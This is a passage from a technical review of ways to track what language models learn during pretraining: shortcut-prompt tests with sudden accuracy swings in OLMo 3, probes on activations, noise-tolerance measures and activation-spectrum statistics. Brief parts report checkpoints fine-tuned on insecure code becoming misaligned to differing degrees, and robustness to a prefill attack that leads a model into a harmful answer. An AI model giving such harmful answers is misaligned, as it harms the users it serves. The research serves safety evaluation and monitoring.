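A sentence's probability falls as it gets longer or uses rarer words, whether or not it is grammatical, so the two sentences in a pair have to match in length and vocabulary. Warstadt and colleagues did this by generating the pairs from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the generated sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Implausibility affects both sentences in a pair equally, so it does little harm to the comparison.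 The lack of variety is more serious, because a model might learn to handle the template without learning to apply the rule in ordinary text.

A model can also get part of the score without any knowledge of grammar. One that used only counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2% on BLiMP, compared with 50% for guessing, 81.5% for GPT-2 and 88.6% for individual people. An early rise in the score may therefore reflect the n-gram phases that Michaelov and colleagues described. Scores for separate areas of grammar are more informative than the total, since GPT-2 scored 89.0% on subject-verb agreement but 70.6% on restrictions on where a question word can come from.

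*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* applies the method to word forms in Pythia and OLMo 3 7B. For example, the researchers compared "books." with "book." after "I love". They included the full stop because "book" alone could be the start of "book clubs". By the end of training, both model families assigned the right form 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one, a log-probability difference of about 3.5 nats.

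In Pythia, learning appeared to begin by about 100 million tokens, around step 48. OLMo 3 7B has no checkpoint that early. The researchers dated the onset from the probability of the correct form, which also rises when a model learns only that a word is common. The gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect forms would better indicate when the model learns the rule. The study included no interventions, so its dates refer only to behaviour.

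Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, counted real and misspelt words in the output of a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. They report a transition that is not visible in the loss curve, but a single model of this size is weak evidence about large runs.

### Prompts that offer a misleading pattern

Grammar scores mostly rise and then level off. Wen, Wu and colleagues found much less orderly behaviour with prompts that offer a shortcut (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, blog post May 2026, revised as a paper that September). They tested OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B), using only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, when the data was randomly shuffled.

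| Test | What the prompt contains | Shortcut answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | positive | negative |
| Repetitive answer | algebra problems whose answer is always 83, then one with a different answer | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then one that breaks the sequence | 4 | 8 |
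| Truthy answer | obviously true and false claims, then "Frogs are reptiles" | true | false |
| Intuitive answer | a bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more; the price of the ball | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about that person's life | none | depends on the person |

Each test has several versions. There are 27 versions in all, most with 200 to 1,000 questions. Only the persona test requires the model to write its answers. Wen and colleagues averaged the results over four random seeds, which changed the worked examples in the prompt. Each model comes from one training run, so the study can't show whether a swing would recur at the same point in a rerun.

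The study's most striking result came from a version of the successive-answer test called "answer+1". A shortened prompt lists 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and ends with 68 − 60. The examples fit both arithmetic and counting up by one equally well, so a model that does the arithmetic will answer 8 and one that continues the sequence will answer 4. The full prompt has 32 examples, so continuing the sequence gives 33.

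OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. With 494 questions, the random error on a score of 81% is about ±3.5 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain the swing. At 2.19 trillion tokens, the model preferred the next number in the sequence on every question. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the score of 0% does not mean that the model had lost the ability to subtract.

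The other tests showed similar reversals. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B identified Adolf Hitler from the listed facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. These swings are less dramatic than they look because the test has only five questions per person, each sampled 200 times, so a change on one question can move the score by 20 points.

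Smaller models often showed no swings because they never stopped taking the shortcut. OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% on a letter-counting version throughout pretraining, and it mostly gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. A test that is much too hard or too easy for a model can't show when the model changes. Developers would have to choose prompts that suit the size of the model they are training, and perhaps replace some as the run progresses.

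Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints. In one test, they trained each copy on the distances and directions from an unnamed city to other places, then asked it to name the city. A similar test used the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. To test for emergent misalignment, they trained copies on insecure code and measured the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Results varied sharply between checkpoints in all three tests. Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less so. If this holds more widely, a safety test that fine-tunes a single checkpoint could give a misleading result for the run as a whole.

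### Checking for noise and artefacts

The researchers considered several mundane explanations for these swings. The swings would mean little if all test scores jumped around during training, so the researchers also ran tests on ten ordinary datasets. These included mathematics problems, general knowledge and the same kind of review classification with the labels the right way round, and their curves were all smooth.

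Other studies suggest that "smooth" is a matter of degree. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed a 13-billion-parameter model through training and saw scores fluctuate in eight of nine categories of ordinary tasks. Many individual answers kept switching between right and wrong until late in the run, much as Chang and colleagues had found for the loss on single tokens. But total scores fluctuated little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.9 points, depending on the category, over the last fifth of the checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found a range of 1.7 points on a science exam over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, which is also far smaller than a swing of 81 points.

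These findings also suggest why the swings are so large. On an ordinary exam, the questions on which a model is nearly undecided have little in common, so changes in its answers largely cancel out. In answer+1, every question follows the same kind of sequence and offers the same shortcut, so a modest shift in the model's preference for that shortcut could flip nearly all the answers together. The 494 questions measure that one preference very precisely, but they are not 494 separate pieces of evidence about the model.

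Wen and colleagues tested whether the scoring caused the swings by plotting P(correct) − P(wrong), and the swings remained. The two answers therefore did not stay almost equally probable while accuracy jumped. The plot does not show how abruptly the underlying preference changed, because the difference also changes fastest when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

The model may also have been so close to switching answers that almost any training step could have changed its choice. To test this, the researchers loaded a checkpoint with its optimiser state (the running averages that determine the size of each parameter adjustment), trained it for one step on randomly chosen documents, and scored it again. The probabilities barely changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, about 17 times the highest rate in the original run. So a single unlucky batch probably didn't cause the collapse. But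 changes too small to notice in one step could add up to a reversal over the roughly 2,400 steps between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, since OLMo 3 32B processes about 8.4 million tokens per step.

The last check averaged the parameters of five successive checkpoints along the swinging curve, which reduced the swings on the successive-answer test but did not remove them. Averaging works fairly well on ordinary benchmarks. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averaged groups of four checkpoints and measured how consistently scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means every later score is higher. Averaging raised this figure on 13 of 14 benchmarks, in one case from 0.24 to 0.75. Nishida and colleagues also found that averaging made most scores steadier.

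Averaging works best when each checkpoint differs from a steady trend by small, independent errors. It helps less on answer+1, which suggests that the swings there are not errors of this kind and last long enough to affect the average. Averaging would also be a poor choice for an indicator because it would respond late. A five-checkpoint average still contains four old checkpoints when a real change first appears.

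### Different tests swing at different times

Wen and colleagues' correlations suggest that what they call "mode-hopping" is more local than the whole-model switch the name implies. On the flipped-answer test, results on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across the same checkpoints. Between reviews and topic classification, the correlation was below 0.1. A checkpoint that ignored the swapped labels on reviews was no more likely than any other to ignore them on questions about business and science.

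Paraphrased versions of the same dataset did move together. The researchers suspect that surface cues matter, since one collection has much longer reviews with more emotional words. Correlations were also higher in larger models. For now, a developer who logs answer+1 learns only about that test and similar ones, and would need a varied set of tests to learn about anything broader. The researchers also found no statistic of activations or gradients that reliably tracked the swings across datasets.

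Still, the tests had some success in predicting results outside the suite. The researchers gave the same further training to two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on robustness to an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue.

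The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also did better than several of its neighbours and the final checkpoints of both pretraining and the stage after it. This makes it less likely that the result is due to the amount of training or the learning rate, which was falling throughout this period. But the researchers chose the pair because its snapshot scores were far apart. Measuring how well a snapshot predicts the results of later training would require the same comparison for many checkpoints chosen without looking at their scores.

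### Do the swings come from competing circuits?

Wen and colleagues explain the swings as competition for limited capacity. On this account, a model contains circuits for shortcuts, which it learned early, and circuits for solving the task properly, and the training data in each period favours one or the other. The May version of the paper described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits" and said that the training data determines which circuits win. The September version refers to "computations" instead. Its abstract says only that the data may determine which ones win, although its introduction still says that the data does.

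The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Identifying a circuit requires interventions on the model's components, and the study reports none. The same behaviour could arise if both computations remained intact and only their relative influence on the output changed. OLMo 3 7B, which has less capacity, often showed no swings at all, and this is also a difficulty for the capacity account. The researchers reply that small models remain stuck with their shortcuts. But the same pattern would appear if swings simply occurred wherever a model's two preferences were nearly balanced.

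The evidence that the data matters is better. Wen and colleagues took training data from periods of the original run when answer+1 had moved towards the shortcut or towards arithmetic, and continued training a 32B checkpoint on each kind. Results stabilised in the intended direction, but kept swinging when the data was chosen at random. In much smaller models, *Dual Process Learning* (2024) also found that training text in which a few words were very common pushed models towards memorised answers for those words and towards using the context for rare ones.

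The size of the effect remains puzzling because the original data was randomly shuffled, so two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have almost the same composition. Either the balance is extremely sensitive to small differences in the data, or the data is only part of the cause.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines a switch of this kind in a two-layer transformer trained to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to classify, which matched one of them. The model could copy the label from the prompt or rely on pairings it had memorised during training. A test with swapped labels, similar to the flipped-answer test, distinguished the two strategies. The model first used the labels in the prompt and later switched to the memorised pairings.

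The researchers then exchanged layers between checkpoints. Replacing the second layer of earlier models with its fully trained version hardly changed their behaviour, provided the initial circuit had already formed. When the researchers fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint, the behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The switch therefore took place in the first layer, where attention heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. Both strategies used the same second-layer heads.

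This was a structural change, and a simple behavioural test detected it. But the two strategies were not separate circuits, and the model shifted gradually and in one direction, whereas OLMo 3 swung back within 40 billion tokens. Researchers could try swapping layers in the same way between the OLMo 3 checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens. If replacing a few layers restored the arithmetic, those layers would be a place to look for the cause.

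Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the swings in behaviour reflect structural change. The tests do add information beyond the loss curve, which was smooth throughout. But without an independent date for any internal change, the tests can't pass the timing test. And if the swings turn out to be shifts in a finely balanced preference, an alarm attached to answer+1 would go off repeatedly without any structural change.

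### How often to measure

Short-lived swings are easy to miss. The collapse in answer+1 came between two good scores 40 billion tokens apart, so it lasted less than 40 billion tokens. If an episode lasts *w* tokens and measurements are *d* tokens apart, with *d* larger than *w*, the chance of measuring during the episode is *w*/*d*. With one measurement every 100 billion tokens, the chance of seeing this collapse was at most 40%. With the Apertus-8B checkpoints, which are about 210 billion tokens apart, it would be at most 19%.

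If sparse measurements all fall in good periods, the curve looks like steady progress. If one falls in a bad period, a brief lapse can look like lasting damage, since the next measurement may be hundreds of billions of tokens away. The smooth OLMo 3 curves in the study of word forms come from 21 main-stage checkpoints, so they don't rule out brief reversals in between. Comparing two models using one checkpoint from each carries the same risk.

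To be sure of measuring an episode at least twice, and so distinguish it from a single bad reading, developers would have to measure at intervals of no more than half its length. For an episode of 40 billion tokens, that is every 20 billion tokens, or about 2,400 steps of OLMo 3 32B. The interval might need to be shorter, because 40 billion is only an upper limit on the length of the collapse. The one-step experiment suggests that measuring at every step would be wasteful, but nobody has published scores from between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, which would show how quickly the model changed.

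Saving checkpoints during the run could settle this with less compute than replay. Developers could score the prompts every few hundred steps and keep the most recent checkpoints in temporary storage, deleting them if no margin moved sharply. If one did, they would save the checkpoints from before and after the change, and researchers could use interventions to find out what had changed inside the model.

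## Probes trained on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on the model's activations. It can detect information before it affects any answer, whereas a behavioural snapshot captures only what reaches the model's output. Unlike label-free activation statistics, probes require labelled examples of whatever developers want to track. A high probe score also does not show that the model uses the information.

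### Fitting a probe at each checkpoint

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied the usual procedure to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart from step 0 to step 36,000. The reference examples were pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The procedure at each checkpoint is:

1. Run the model on every sentence and save the activations at each layer, averaged over the sentence's tokens.
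2. For each layer, fit a linear classifier to the training pairs. It computes a score *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and the sign of the score decides the class.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs.
4. Average the accuracy over the layers. The onset step is the first checkpoint at which this average reaches 70%.

The model's parameters stay fixed while the probe trains. Each measurement requires only the current checkpoint and the reference examples, so developers could take measurements during the training run. All the experiments in the study took about six hours on a laptop.

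A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of activations can separate the classes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes this from testing whether the information is present at all, and describes a non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. If a linear probe starts to succeed partway through training, information the model already had may therefore have become easier to read.

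Guessing is also too low a baseline, because even random parameters pass traces of a change in the activations from one position to another. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* added a vector to the activations of one of nine numbered sentences and trained a probe at the end of the prompt to identify that sentence. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37.2% of the time at step 0, before any training, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

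Probes on untrained models can score even higher on ordinary linguistic tasks. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed 290 checkpoints of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. At step 0, the probes already scored above 60 out of 100 on identifying parts of speech, probably because each word has a random but fixed vector that a probe can memorise. Developers should therefore fit the same probe at step 0 and log the improvement over it. They also need to know how well a classifier can do from the words alone.

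### Decodable information that the model does not use

After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe in the nine-sentence experiment identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. When asked which sentence the researchers had altered, the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the final base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. An alert based on the probe would have triggered long before the model could report the answer.

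The size of such a gap depends on the experiment. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the final model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

Part of the delay between a probe's success and the model's can come from the last step of the computation. A transformer scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector by a row of numbers for that token. The table of these rows, called the readout, has to be learned too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb should be "are", not "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's verb choice was still at chance. Probes that saw only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so surface cues do not explain the result.

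He and colleagues tested whether the readout was responsible by combining activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 readout reduced the next-token loss on step-256 activations by 1.50 nats, so the step-256 readout was lagging behind the activations. But no intermediate readout could extract the right verb from the early activations of Pythia-6.9B, so the activations also had to change for that task.

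The researchers also trained 31-million-parameter models with different learning rates for the readout. A higher rate closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. An early jump in a behavioural snapshot's test score may therefore mean that the readout has caught up with information the model already had.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied prompts that assign tasks to six entities and then ask for one entity's task. In one analysis of Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2% over pretraining, while the model's accuracy reached only 61.0%. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the right task on 95.3% of the questions the model got wrong. However, a planned test found no clear difference between the two onsets. Probe accuracy was already above chance at the first checkpoint,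 so its true onset is unknown.

A probe can find the right answer when the model gets it wrong, even if the model hasn't lost the information on the way to its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose A and B are each correct half the time, and a model always scores A at 0 but scores B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is. The model always answers A, yet B's score always reveals the right answer. A probe on the activations would be right on every error, but so would a classifier that saw only the output scores. When Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two kinds of classifier on the final Pythia-1.4B model's errors, they detected no advantage for the activations.

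Interventions provide more direct evidence of what a direction can do. On questions that Pythia-1.4B had answered wrongly, the researchers pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the correct one, along directions taken from the probe's weights. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. Random pushes of the same size corrected 5, 12 and 21. The model became much more responsive to these directions between steps 1,000 and 8,000, although part of the difference may be because the researchers chose a different layer at each checkpoint. The result does not prove that the model relies on the same directions when nobody intervenes. In the bracket-matching study of Pythia-1B, the evidence that the model used what the probe found also came from interventions, not from probe accuracy.

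### Refitting the probe or freezing it

Researchers can refit a probe at every checkpoint to measure whether the information is still linearly decodable, even if it now lies elsewhere in the activations. If they instead fit one probe and apply it unchanged, they measure whether that probe's direction still separates the classes.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4% in accuracy, while refitted probes fell from the same level to 79.2%. About half of the frozen probe's decline therefore came from its becoming outdated.

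Pretraining moves these directions much further. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the sets of directions used by probes at successive BERT checkpoints. It was around 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when probe scores were rising steeply, and still 5° to 20° at the end of training. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so these angles are not rates of change. Between models trained from different seeds, the angle was always above 80°, so a probe fitted to a small trial run would be almost useless on the main run.

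A frozen probe can also raise a false alarm when the computation has not changed. If an earlier layer starts writing information in a new direction and later layers start reading from that direction, the model's output stays the same but the frozen probe fails. Logging a retrained probe as well helps to interpret the failure. If only the frozen probe's accuracy falls, the information has moved to a new direction. If both fall, the information has become harder to decode, though neither result shows whether a circuit has changed.

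Both methods can work online, as long as the frozen probe comes from an earlier checkpoint.

### Trustworthiness probes on Amber

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large application of probes to language models. It used five datasets, covering truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness. The researchers fitted a separate classifier at each of Amber's 32 layers in each of 360 checkpoints, or 11,520 classifiers per dataset. The classifiers used the activations at the last token of each sentence, with four fifths of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

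Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated for the rest of the run, and was highest in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that models can distinguish these concepts early, but the concepts' labels overstate some of the results. For robustness, the probe only had to detect sentences in which 5% of the letters had changed case, and a model can represent that change without being robust to it.

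Qian and colleagues also tested whether the directions affected behaviour. They took the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and subtracted its average activation on untruthful examples from its average on truthful ones. They then added a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations of AmberChat, a version of the finished model fine-tuned for conversation. This raised the share of answers judged truthful from 39% to 73%, while a vector computed from AmberChat's own activations raised it to 70%. The direction found halfway through pretraining therefore still affected answers after the rest of pretraining and fine-tuning. The experiment does not show when the model began to use that direction, because the researchers intervened only on the fine-tuned model.

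They also estimated how strongly each layer's activations depended on the input and on the labels. Both rose at first, then dependence on the input fell while dependence on the labels kept rising. The released checkpoints were too far apart to show the start of this sequence, so they trained a model again on the first portion of Amber's data and saved checkpoints more often.

### Onsets and saturation in OLMo 2 1B

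Reblitz-Richardson used four sets of sentence pairs. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

| Probe | Example of a contrast | Word-only baseline | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
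| Compositional moral pairs | lied to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

In the compositional pairs, the action is the same in both sentences and a milder word changes its moral character. The onsets suggest that the model learns to represent moral words first and moral meaning in context later. But Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the onsets follow exactly the same order as the word-only baselines. This order could arise simply because some datasets are easier to separate by vocabulary.

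The last two onsets are also too close to rank. The onset of 5,000 steps comes from averaging four ways of dividing the compositional pairs into training and test sets, which individually gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The syntax onset of 6,000 comes from a single run of the probe. Each test set contained only 40 compositional pairs, or 80 sentences, so at an accuracy near 70% the standard error for one layer is about 5 percentage points. When accuracy rises slowly, an error of that size can shift the onset by thousands of steps.

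A stricter test supports the claim that the model represents moral meaning in context. The compositional pairs came in four types, which varied the motive, the target, the consequence or people's roles. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth must handle mostly new vocabulary. On the finished model it reached 85%, against 60% for a classifier given only the words. During early training, accuracy on this test passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. The onset in the table is two thousand steps later, so the measured onset depends on the probe and scoring rule as well as on the model.

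For moral words, average accuracy was about 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. This flattening is called saturation. Once the probe classifies nearly every held-out example correctly, accuracy can't be used to detect further changes, however large. Saturation is a particular problem for suites with widely spaced checkpoints. The earliest official BERT checkpoint, at step 20,000, was already close to the final scores on many tasks, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had to train their own models to study the rise.

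A second measure, codelength, is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a representation that needs an elaborate probe has a higher (worse) codelength than one that a simple probe can read. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after the ordinary score levelled off at around step 10,000, which means the information was still becoming easier to extract.

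### Critical noise and the size of activations

Reblitz-Richardson proposes a different remedy for saturation, called fragility, which measures how much noise a probe can withstand. After training the probe on clean activations, one adds random noise to the test activations and increases it until accuracy falls below 60%. A layer's critical noise is the smallest standard deviation *σ* at which this happens, from a fixed list of values between 0.1 and 100. A low value means the representation is fragile.

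Averaged over layers, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy barely changed. Late layers tolerated 14.7 times as much noise as early layers at step 10,000 and 7.1 times as much at step 36,000. At first sight, critical noise seems to reveal structure that accuracy missed.

Most of the increase in noise tolerance was an effect of scale. Adding noise with standard deviation *σ* to each activation changes the probe's score by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. A sentence is misclassified if this change carries its score across zero, so the tolerable noise is proportional to the sentence's distance from the boundary, |*w*·*h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖. If all the activations are multiplied by eight, dividing *w* by eight gives exactly the same classifications. The distance from the boundary and the tolerable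 noise are then eight times larger, even though the representation contains the same information.

In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size of activations grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint and repeated the measurements. The ratio between late and early layers shrank to about 2 (between 1.8 and 3.1). Average critical noise no longer declined after saturation and rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. The remaining factor of 2 may also be an artefact, because rescaling does not correct for differences in how activations spread across directions.

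The paper recommends the rescaled measure for comparing layers and the raw one for comparisons within a layer, including between checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints with the raw measure is risky during pretraining because a layer's activations can change size, as Merrill found in OLMo 7B, and rescaling each checkpoint removed the decline in average critical noise. A developer who logs critical noise should rescale it at every checkpoint, or the curve may mostly track activation size.

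One difference between models remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three collections of text: fables and fairy tales, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin as a control. The three resulting models had almost identical probe accuracy, at 74%, 75% and 75%. The model trained on moral statements was more fragile, with an average critical noise of 5.63, compared with 7.38 for the fables and 6.94 for Darwin.

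That model also had smaller activations. It remained the most fragile in a reanalysis that corrected for this and replaced the coarse list of noise levels with an exact calculation, at 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two models. The correction removed about two thirds of the gap in the exact raw values, and the 95% interval for the difference from the fables model, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero. Two models with equal probe accuracy may therefore differ in how robustly they represent something. Fragility has little support so far as a way to detect changes during pretraining after accuracy has saturated, because the corrected curve was flat.

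### Probes that predict benchmark scores

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. During pretraining, they used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. To create labels, they had a checkpoint answer each training question eight times and recorded the share of correct answers. The probe predicts this share from the activations produced by the question alone, so the model no longer has to write out an answer.

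Their most accurate design, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that runs alongside the main one. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, adds a compressed version of the main model's activations at the corresponding depth, and passes the result on. The final layer turns its vector at the last token into a predicted probability of success. The probe can therefore combine information from different layers and positions in ways a linear probe cannot.

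The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right receives a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On OLMo 3 7B at step 800,000, the submodel probe averaged 0.79 across the benchmarks, while a linear probe and a prediction based on the loss on the question both averaged 0.58. Results ranged from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on one set of programming problems, which had only 64 test questions.

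Probes trained on early checkpoints still worked on later ones. In OLMo 3 7B, a probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.75 on the last pretraining checkpoint. In the 32B model, a probe from step 100,000 had an AUROC of 0.75 at step 656,000. In Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.74 at the end of pretraining.

Once the probe is trained, evaluating a checkpoint takes about 3 minutes instead of about 47. Collecting answers takes 5.9 hours and training the probe takes 2.5 hours, so the method saves time overall from the twelfth evaluation onwards. The savings are larger for models that write long chains of reasoning, for which Liu and colleagues measured a 232-fold speed-up per evaluation.

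The probe may be less suited to monitoring than its AUROC figures suggest. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks questions at a single checkpoint. A probe that had learned only which questions are hard could score well at every checkpoint without detecting that the model had improved or deteriorated. On Apertus, the squared error of the earliest probe rose from 0.080 to 0.138 over the run, while its AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74.

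A test with deliberately damaged models shows the same weakness. When the researchers added random noise to the parameters of OLMo 3 7B, its average score fell 20.6 points, from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's prediction fell only 6 points, from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe's AUROC on the damaged model was still 0.76. Developers might detect a severe failure with such a probe, but they would need to run the full benchmark to learn how severe it was.

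A probe that accurately predicts benchmark scores would still monitor performance rather than structure, because a model can replace one computation with another while its scores stay the same. Even a perfect predictor of ordinary benchmark scores would have missed OLMo 3 32B's collapse on answer+1.

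## Statistics of activations and routing that need no labels

Unlike probes, activation statistics need no labels, only a fixed set of reference texts. They may respond to changes nobody anticipated, but they don't show what changed.

### Effective rank and the decay exponent

Each reference text yields an activation vector, so several thousand texts form a cloud of points that is wider in some directions than in others. The cloud's covariance matrix gives these directions and the variance along each one, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. This list of variances is the activation spectrum.

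Effective rank, or RankMe, estimates how many directions the cloud uses. If *p*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of the total variance, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

When *k* directions share the variance equally, RankMe is *k*. When one direction has all of it, RankMe is 1.

The decay exponent α describes how quickly the variances fall, on the assumption that σᵢ is proportional to *i*^(−α). Researchers estimate it by plotting ln σᵢ against ln *i*, fitting a straight line and reversing the sign of its slope. With four directions, the two statistics compare as follows:

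| α | Variances | Shares of the total | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% each | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 48%, 24%, 16%, 12% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 70%, 18%, 8%, 4% | 2.4 |

Doubling every activation quadruples all the variances but leaves both statistics unchanged, so they avoid the scale problem that distorted critical noise. But a single direction can still dominate RankMe. If 100 directions have equal variance and the variance of one grows 901-fold, RankMe falls from 100 to about 2, even though the other 99 haven't changed. Merrill found a few activations outgrowing the rest in an OLMo 7B model, so such false alarms are a realistic concern.

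### Three phases in Pythia and OLMo 2

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed both statistics for checkpoints of Pythia (160M to 12B) and OLMo 2 (1B and 7B). They ran 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, and used the last layer's activations at the final token. The loss fell almost steadily, while the spectrum went through three phases:

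| Phase | Timing | Spectrum | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | while the learning rate is rising | variance collapses onto a few directions | repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | after warmup | RankMe rises two- to threefold, α falls | predictions increasingly match phrase frequencies in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | after this match peaks | RankMe falls, α rises | accuracy on trivia questions climbs sharply |

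The researchers measured the match with phrase frequencies in Pythia. For each token of an answer, they found the longest preceding phrase that also occurred in the training data and estimated the next token's probability from the tokens that followed that phrase in the data. About 89% of these phrases had five tokens or fewer, so the measure mostly captures the short-phrase statistics that Michaelov and colleagues tracked.

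Across checkpoints, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, correlated with RankMe at between −0.62 and −0.89, depending on the model. A lower RankMe does not necessarily mean a better model, because SciQ accuracy rose during both of the later phases, first while RankMe was rising and then while it was falling. A developer watching a live run would recognise the peak only after RankMe had started to fall, and the fall might not last. OLMo 2 7B, for example, went through further expansion and compression later in training.

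The phases may not reflect structural change. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced them in a simple linear model trained to classify examples, but only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is far larger than the activation vector. The phases could therefore result from learning common tokens before rare ones, without any new circuit. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

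In one intervention, removing the ten directions with the most variance left Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.9% compared with 83.8%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, which is about chance for four options. A change confined to the highest-variance directions could therefore change RankMe substantially with little effect on SciQ accuracy.

RankMe also changes when the training method changes. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, it rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. The fall in RankMe thus accompanied a loss of variety in the model's answers. However, developers would need to expect RankMe to shift at every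 planned change of training stage.

### Early shifts and the effect of batch size

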